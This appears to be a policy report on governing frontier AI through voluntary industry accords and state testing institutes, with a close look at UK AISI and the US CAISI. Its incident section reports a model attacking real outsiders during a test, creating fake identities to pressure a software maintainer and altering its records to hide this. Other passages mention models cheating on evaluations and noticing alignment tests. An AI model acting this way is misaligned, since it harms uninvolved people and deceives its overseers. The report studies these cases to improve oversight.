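The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the accord's first deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

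This is progress, since the accord had no dates when the companies signed it. It also shows that a sponsor can tighten a voluntary code by persuasion. But the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they might audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The pledges also remain voluntary. The standards are "internal", so unless the task force asks for more, each company will decide how strict to make its own.

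### How companies behaved after signing

Two studies have measured what followed the earlier codes. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

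A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of weight security, and some of those companies may have had decent security. Weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so it has good commercial reasons to guard them whatever it has promised a government. It may also have security reasons to say little about how. The result is still bad news for a government, because an official relying on public documents couldn't have told whether three of the sixteen companies were careless with their weights or ten were.

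*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or said at what level of capability they would pause development.

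These scores measure documents, not conduct, and a company with a thin framework could have careful engineers, or the reverse. The criteria also go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 20% isn't evidence of a breach. It is better evidence that the code was loose enough for a company to satisfy with a document that risk managers elsewhere would consider inadequate.

Companies also missed or weakened some of their promises. The twelve frameworks left eight of the twenty signatories without one, although all had promised to publish by February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, several weeks before it published a full safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking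 its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and no one had the authority to decide who was right.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise to hold back its own training if its safety measures weren't ready, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while others went on. Both companies had an argument, since a careful developer that falls behind loses its influence over how the others behave. But keeping these commitments would have slowed the companies relative to competitors, and the theory predicts drift in such cases. Each company made the decision itself, and no sponsor was in a position to refuse.

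### The case for relying on industry

None of this shows that a government would have done better by writing the rules itself. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends private standards, which are specifications that companies and other interested parties agree on and adopt voluntarily. Such standards already govern much of the internet and mobile telephony. Mueller and Yoo argue that private standards draw on the people closest to the technology and can change quickly when it does. Standards can also compete until users find out which works best, and a successful one can spread across borders without a treaty.

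They don't claim the result is ideal. Following the economist Harold Demsetz, they warn against rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable one. The proper comparison is with the regulation that real legislatures produce, which may be slow and out of date. They accept that industry can capture a standards body and that the people with the most technical expertise often have interests that differ from the public's. They think good institutional design can keep these problems manageable.

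Mueller and Yoo make a good argument for open procedures with many participants, such as those of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets core internet protocols largely through mailing lists that anyone may join. But executives agreed the 2026 accord over lunch, from a draft that one of them had circulated. Mueller and Yoo also distinguish standards from broad principles, which give developers little practical guidance. The accord, a one-page text that calls for "robust internal controls", is closer to a principle.

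The accord could still lead to standards, since its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Whether Mueller and Yoo's argument eventually applies will depend on who else gets into those meetings.

Shared goals are another reason to trust companies with the drafting, and the accord's promise about hacking is a plausible example. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments, and no company wants its product to break into a stranger's network. Their drafting probably served the public well here, because they knew from experience what had gone wrong. But the accord also lets the company decide whether to adopt expensive remedies, such as suspending a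 training run until it understands how a model got out.

### Good practice or unexamined practice

A government may base a code on what companies already do because it has compared the alternatives and found this one good, or because it couldn't think of anything else to ask for. The code could be identical in both cases. The difference appears later, when the technology changes and someone has to notice that the old practice no longer works.

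The official can look for signs that the sponsor exercised judgement. One sign is that the sponsor can explain why it chose this practice over another company's. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, compared with 35% for the best actual framework. A sponsor able to compare the frameworks could therefore have asked for much more without inventing new practices. Another sign is that the sponsor rejected something the companies proposed. The official can also ask what evidence would lead the sponsor to change the commitment. For a biological evaluation, a good answer might be that recent models all get nearly full marks, so the test no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones.

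The Seoul commitments do fairly well here, because the British government had some basis for choosing. It had published a survey of safety practices at frontier developers in October 2023 and set up its testing institute soon afterwards. The Biden administration had no equivalent institute when it announced its commitments in July 2023, although its national laboratories knew a great deal about nuclear and biological weapons. Only the Seoul commitments included a promise to stop, but the credit for that may belong to Anthropic rather than to British expertise, because Anthropic had made a similar promise in its own policy before the British institute existed.

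The 2026 accord fits the theory less well than its industry authorship suggests. By then the US government had CAISI, whose staff tested frontier models, and it could have asked them for a draft but appears to have preferred not to. The vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Trump said the companies should police themselves. The administration had political reasons too. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and The Straits Times cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump. None of this establishes why the administration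 accepted an industry draft, but a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation.

More testers would therefore probably not have produced a stricter accord in September. They could make more difference if the task force asks to see the minimum standards that the companies have promised for the end of January, because it will need people who can tell strict standards from weak ones.

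## Measuring the gap in pay, budgets and computing power

People who can tell a strict safety standard from a weak one are expensive, and so are the models and computers they work with. The official can roughly measure the competence gap by comparing what governments and developers spend on all three.

Comparing total budgets can mislead, because a frontier developer spends most of its money on building and running models, and a government doesn't need to match that spending to check one. It is better to compare how many people each side assigns to a single task, such as testing whether a model can break into computer networks, what it pays them, and how much computing power and what access to the model they have.

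Spending is only a proxy for competence. If a developer cooperates, the official can measure the gap more directly by having both teams run the same test on the same model. If the government's testers get the model to succeed 5% of the time and the developer's staff get 30%, the government's tests are missing most of what the model can do.

### Pay

UK AISI openly advertises what it pays AI specialists. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advertisement for technical staff, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance":

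| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance nearly doubles pay at the top level. Earlier advertisements listed the same top salary of £145,000, with a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, so the total stayed the same when the base rose. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base to a pension, but nothing on the allowance. At the top level this adds about £21,600 a year and brings the package to roughly £167,000, or $217,000 at $1.30 to the pound.

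The main US federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000 a year, although some agencies have permission to pay more. The British allowance therefore raises the pay of the institute's best-paid staff to about what American civil servants can already earn.

Figures for developers are rougher. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers earn from about $50,000, for a university postdoc, to more than $30 million, for a few superstars. *The OpenAI Pay Ratchet Effect* (JL, 2026), a blog post that reproduces a news story, gives a median of $538,860 for AI jobs. That can't be right for AI jobs in general, but it is plausible for the leading companies, where much of the pay comes as shares. Someone who left a $500,000 job for UK AISI's top level would give up more than half their income.

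A single $30 million pay package would use up three years of CAISI's budget, but a testing institute has little need for people who earn that much. The relevant pay gap is for the engineers and scientists who run a developer's evaluations, and governments can recruit some of these people for less than the companies pay. UK AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at its salaries, and its research leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

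Civil service pay policy seems a more likely reason for the institute's lower pay than a lack of money, since a hundred people on its top package would cost about £17 million a year, a quarter of its budget. CAISI's problem is its budget, because the same hundred people would cost more than twice what it has. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stints make the loss of income easier to accept, but the centre then has to replace people soon after they have learned the job.

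### Budgets

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, or about $86 million.

This comparison makes the US government look somewhat weaker than it is. The congressional statement on the 2026 budget, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs at least $55 million to NIST's research and measurement work on AI, and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. Some of NIST's other scientists can presumably help CAISI, as can the weapons experts at the national laboratories. The British figure also excludes the supercomputers that UK AISI can use but that other budgets pay for.

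Congress considered several funding increases for CAISI in 2026. In June, a bipartisan draft bill proposed $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That would give the centre slightly more money than the British institute. Later that month, the House science committee approved a narrower bill proposing $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported amendments to raise the amount and thought it should perhaps go higher still.

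These bills would only authorise the spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. The 2027 budget year began in October 2026 under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled. Until they are settled, the official should plan around $10 million.

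Both institutes look small next to a developer. CAISI's annual budget is at most a few percent of the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop one leading model. A developer's spending on safety would be a fairer comparison, because most of its other spending has no counterpart in a testing institute. However, no frontier developer appears to publish an annual figure for safety spending that an official could use.

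Such a figure would be hard to calculate even for an honest company, because safety work and ordinary research often use the same computers and the same training runs. After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI restricted the environment in which it trained models. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that most of the computing power OpenAI gave to certain training experiments on its Astra models from 20 July to 6 August went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements. That computing power could be counted as safety spending or as the cost of restarting research. The official will learn more by asking how many staff worked on a particular evaluation, for how many weeks, and how much computing power they gave the model.

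### Computing power

UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through the country's AI Research Resource and supercomputing programme. It shares these machines with other users, so their value can't be added to the £66 million. The institute can use them for its own research and for testing open-weight models. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, where somebody has to pay for each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word). Evaluators limit how many tokens a model can read and write during a test.

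The choice of limit can greatly change the result. AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability* warns that tests run with little computing power can make models look less capable than they are. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) covered the briefing on 3 July. The experiments behind the briefing used up to 12 models and seven sets of tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes most of these experiments in detail.

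Two of the sets tested hacking. One had 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other was a simulated network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. The testers ran each model five times on every task. They allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the 71 tasks and 100 million on the network, and recorded how far the model had got at each level of token use.

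Models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only after they had used at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have reported that models could neither solve those narrow tasks nor complete The Last Ones.

The institute also estimated models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI had earlier estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The best models in the July briefing had a horizon of about two hours at that limit and about 14 hours at 50 million tokens.

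The low token limit also made progress look slower than it was. With 2.5 million tokens, the institute had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A government that never raised its limit would underestimate new models by a growing margin, even if its testers made no mistakes.

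The evidence is strongest for hacking. On the 71 tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are probably too low. The testers told models when they had succeeded, which could be unrealistic in other fields, but a hacker usually knows whether they have got in. More tokens made little difference elsewhere. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added less than half a point on a set of difficult medical conversations, and nearly doubling an already generous limit added about 0.3 percentage points on one software test. The official therefore doesn't need to buy the largest possible test in every field, because testers can raise the limit in steps and stop when the scores level off.

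### What $10 million buys at OpenAI's rate

Developers also use large amounts of computing power to help their own staff. Many researchers now give work such as writing code or watching experiments to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put a price on this. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. Over a working year of 250 days, that comes to

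$2,400 × 250 = $600,000.

CAISI's whole $10 million budget would cover the AI use of about 17 such researchers at $600,000 each, leaving nothing for their pay.

The calculation applies only to one point in time. In mid-August the median was a little over $600 a day, and at that rate the same budget would have covered about 67 researchers. At the growth rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, doubling CAISI's budget would make up for about one month of growth. This pace can't last, since another twelve doublings would take the median to almost $10 million a day. But some researchers are already far above the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day, and two people who kept that up for a year would exceed CAISI's budget.

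List prices probably overstate what this costs OpenAI, which doesn't have to pay itself a profit. The company also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A government would pay closer to the list price unless the developer gave it a discount, which the developer could also withdraw.

The same data make headcounts harder to compare. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. This measures only running time, and researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. An official comparing a ministry and a company with 20 testers each should also ask which models the testers can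 use and how much they can spend on them.

### How much an evaluator needs

An evaluator can reply that these gaps matter little because measuring a model costs far less than developing one. The British institute's own costs support this. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times.

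At those prices, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks would cost only a few thousand dollars per model. Longer tasks would cost much more. The July briefing estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. The last row of this table assumes one billion tokens per attempt at the same price per token:

| Test of one model | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Total |
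|---|---|---|---|
| 71 hacking tasks, average cost | 355 | $10 | $3,550 |
| 71 hacking tasks, highest cost | 355 | $60 | $21,300 |
| 100 week-long tasks | 500 | $200–$1,200 | $100,000–$600,000 |

CAISI can easily afford the first two rows. The last would take 1% to 6% of its budget to test each model in one field, not counting the trial runs testers need to get the best performance from a new model. Testing ten models a year this way would cost $1 million to $6 million in tokens alone.

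Falling prices will help evaluators, as the July briefing points out, but they will also help attackers. If the price of a token falls by 90%, a criminal with $1,000 can run a model for ten times as long. A test of what that criminal could do must then allow ten times as many tokens, so the evaluator's bill stays about the same. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This is useful to officials because many more people can afford a successful break-in that costs $200 than one that costs $200,000.

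The reply is largely right about present-day tests. A government can afford to test models seriously without matching a developer's computing budget, and for now it should probably spend more on people than on tokens. Thirty testers on UK AISI's top package would cost about $6.5 million, so even CAISI's budget could pay them and leave $3.5 million for tokens and everything else. But a team that small would struggle to cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control at every major developer.

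### What money cannot buy

Some of the gap would remain even if the budget were ten times larger. Anthropic supplied UK AISI with two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model for testing. The newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks from start to finish. If Anthropic had supplied only the older version, the institute would have underestimated the model, and spending more on tests might not have revealed the mistake.

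Developers also control what outsiders can publish. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a government with excellent staff might be unable to check METR's main conclusion from the published assessment.

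Testers can run out of time before they run out of money. A larger budget lets them run more attempts at once, but some tasks need one long attempt in which the model builds on its earlier work. In the British experiments, splitting a fixed number of tokens among several shorter attempts worked best for questions a model could answer directly, and less well for software and mathematics tasks it had to work through on a computer. If a company gives the government a model five days before release, an eight-day test won't finish in time, however much the government spends.

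## Building a state testing institute: the United Kingdom

UK AISI is probably the most serious attempt by any government to find out for itself what frontier models can do. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in November 2023. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better than they did then. According to AISI's progress reports, by February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 researchers and begun testing models before release.

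### Design choices

In May 2024 AISI called itself a "startup inside the government" and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests and with which it competes for staff. It has the prime minister's backing, and its technical allowances raise specialists' pay far above the usual civil service scale.

Higher pay didn't remove every obstacle to hiring. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes several that remained in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Civil service recruiters often hide candidates' names and use standard interview panels, which can make rare technical skills harder to recognise. Security clearance is slow and can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. The institute piloted "class approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping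 interviews and oversight. Officials who want to copy the institute should probably negotiate such exemptions before advertising the first job.

Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They brought practical knowledge that companies rarely write down. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. State testers can use secret information about threats when they design a test, an advantage that AISI pointed out in 2024.

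The institute also writes its own test software, Inspect, which it released publicly in April 2024. Inspect gives a model prompts and tools, runs the test and helps score the answers. Testers can run the same test on models from different companies without using any company's software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect.

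Research grants increase the number of experts who work for neither the government nor a frontier developer. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, which the institute funds with partners, announced its first 60 research projects and brought its total funding to £27 million.

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to create one. It also isn't asking for the power to set rules. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on good practice, which could later become the basis of formal standards. Not having these powers may help the institute keep companies candid.

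### Findings that developers could not supply

Some of the institute's most useful work compares companies. In July 2026 it reported that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister can use this figure to estimate how soon anyone with enough hardware will be able to run models that match today's best at hacking, without safeguards. A company that sells closed models could make the same comparison, but it would have a commercial interest in the result. The figure covers only hacking, and other abilities may spread faster or slower.

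The institute has also tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it can compare new models with many earlier ones. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, according to AISI. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on expert tasks that no model could complete a year earlier, and on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to explore and fully control. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (appsecadventures, 2026), a summary of the results, gives a success rate of 73% on the expert tasks. On the network, the model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

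The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts, gentic.news reports. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of that difference. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on the institute's other network, a simulated industrial control system, which is stronger evidence of progress because no earlier model had succeeded there. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to vulnerable networks, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

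Some of the institute's research covers questions that developers have little reason to pursue. For a study published in *Science* in December 2025, institute staff and university researchers had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer that found this would have had little to gain from publishing it.

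### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, one of the institute's own tests went wrong when AI models acted against real people or organisations. Staff were comparing a new simulated network with an older one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. They gave the models open internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real targets, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

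In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It set up fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

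The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and the institute noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual internet traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

The institute accepts that it made several mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also misconfigured some of the instructions, so that the task seemed to have no permitted solution, and it never told the models to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because models also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The software developer Simon Willison rightly placed the responsibility on the institute, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies"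 (Willison (2026)).

#### Why the model attacked

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. If it really believed they were part of the simulation, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue, with simulated tools and no internet, or asked it about the situation.

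After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always supported carrying on. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

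The investigators then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem was more general. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
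| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low scores are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, the main reason was usually a practical obstacle, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have carried it out. The newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test (a test of whether they act as intended), which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's high score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said that its tool results were fabricated.

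Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It confirms the count of nine runs and notes that open internet access, which was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, no longer is. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The institute says it can't tell. A government with only the developer's assessment might not have known that the question was open.

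The institute still needed Anthropic's help to investigate. The two organisations agreed on terms for sharing the full records, and the investigators relied heavily on the models' unedited reasoning, which a developer can withhold.

#### The skill that safe testing demands

Technical expertise about models is not enough to test them safely. Anthropic surely has plenty of it, yet its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into strangers' systems during hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company didn't find it until August.

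The British institute already had some warning. In April it reported that an AI agent in a restricted environment on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. On 21 July, four days before the attacks began, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Its researchers therefore knew that models looked for unintended routes, but the people who set up this test still left internet access open.

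After the incident, the institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most testing only around the end of September. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it placed in its own "critical" category for hacking ability. A new institute should therefore budget for security engineers as well as model experts, and give them the authority to stop a test. Otherwise, an accident may leave it unable to test a model when the government most needs the results.

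### Objections to the institute

#### Staff from the companies

Someone who has spent years at OpenAI may share its ideas about which risks are normal, and someone who hopes to work there next may hesitate to embarrass it. The institute doesn't appear to publish figures on where its staff go when they leave, so outsiders can't tell how common the second case is. Wallich went to a non-profit, but one example doesn't show what most staff do.

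The institute's publications don't suggest that it protects the companies. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and a month later it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 the worst score of all. It is harder to check whether the institute's former company staff have overlooked some questions.

A government could make staff wait before joining a company they had tested. But a long wait would put off applicants who are already accepting much lower pay, and companies would benefit less from hiring people who know what worries a government. An official could start by publishing where leavers go, which would cost almost nothing.

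#### Access that depends on goodwill

The institute's weak position became obvious in September 2026. Early that month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had skipped this step, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration reversed the decision in October, after 17 days by Cavanaugh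 and Camilleri's count.

By late October the institute had access to Mythos 5.1 after all, since its investigators included the model in their 100 scenarios. Voluntary access had therefore not ended, but it came too late for a test before release. A British law might have put pressure on Anthropic, but it would have done little about a request from the company's own government.

The institute's comparison of open-weight and closed models roughly indicates how well Britain could test AI if American companies stopped cooperating. Its testers could still examine open-weight models, which were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and could pay to use the companies' public products with the safeguards on. This is far more than most governments could do, but it would be poor preparation for a sudden jump in closed models' abilities.

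#### Findings that need not change a release

A company can read the institute's results and release the model anyway. The results may also come late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the institute did not publish its finding about attacks on outsiders until 28 September. Wallich acknowledges that evaluations tend to lag behind the use of models.

The institute replies that it works with companies before release and supports their decisions about safety. Some evidence supports this. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote in the same month that British and American government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that the company had restructured them as a result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri,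 citing the ministry's annual report, put the total number of vulnerabilities found before release in the dozens.

These accounts come from the companies and the institute's own ministry, which all have reasons to present the arrangement as a success. A company would usually want to make these changes anyway, because flaws in its safeguards are embarrassing and fixing them rarely delays a product for long. Neither company described postponing a release because of what the institute found. The evidence therefore supports the view that the institute provides expert help on shared goals, but there is much less evidence on whether it can restrain a company when safety is expensive.

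### Signs that an institute is learning

An institute could employ a hundred capable people and still mostly confirm what developers tell it. The easiest way for an official to detect this is to have the staff write down the scores they expect from a new model, then run their own tests, before they see the company's results. The staff should be able to find out why any of their results differ from the company's. If the results never differ, the official should check whether the institute is only repeating the company's tests.

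The tests should also change. The British institute began by questioning chatbots, moved on to self-contained hacking tasks and then built simulated networks as models mastered the easier tests. An official can ask which tests the institute dropped in the past year and what replaced them.

Another good sign is a reassuring result that comes with a specific account of how it could be wrong. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for signs that four models would sabotage AI safety research and confirmed none. But in an earlier post on this work, AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this. A developer summarizing the work could easily report the result and leave out the warning.

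The July incident suggests also checking whether the institute acts on its own findings. The official could pick three of its recent papers and ask the people who run its tests what they now do differently as a result. In late July 2026, the staff who had left internet access open would have struggled to answer that question about the paper on cheating.

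## Keeping a testing institute independent of its own government: the United States

A government with its own testing institute still governs indirectly. Ministers can't run a hacking test themselves, so they depend on staff who can, and those staff may publish something that embarrasses the government or helps an attacker. In the theory's terms this is delegation, but the trade-off between competence and control remains. If ministers control the staff tightly, good people may leave and outsiders may stop believing the results.

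The American testing centre, CAISI, has had trouble staying independent of its government since early 2025. It has lost at least three directors, and its staff have stopped publishing their evaluations.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. Within a few months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had agreed to work with it. Congress hadn't passed a law to establish it, so a later administration could change or close it without asking Congress.

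Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025 but left the institute in place. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in early February. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports later that month that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mostly people still on probation. The reported cuts included most of the institute's staff, because the institute was so new. It survived, but the episode shows how a general staff cut could remove most of a young institute's staff without anyone deciding to close it.

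In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's work changed less than the new name and Lutnick's remarks suggest. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that by July 2026 it had "quietly become a key hub" for judging the threats from AI systems.

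The change to CAISSI in autumn 2026 followed Trump's order that the executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains.

### Hiring a director from a company

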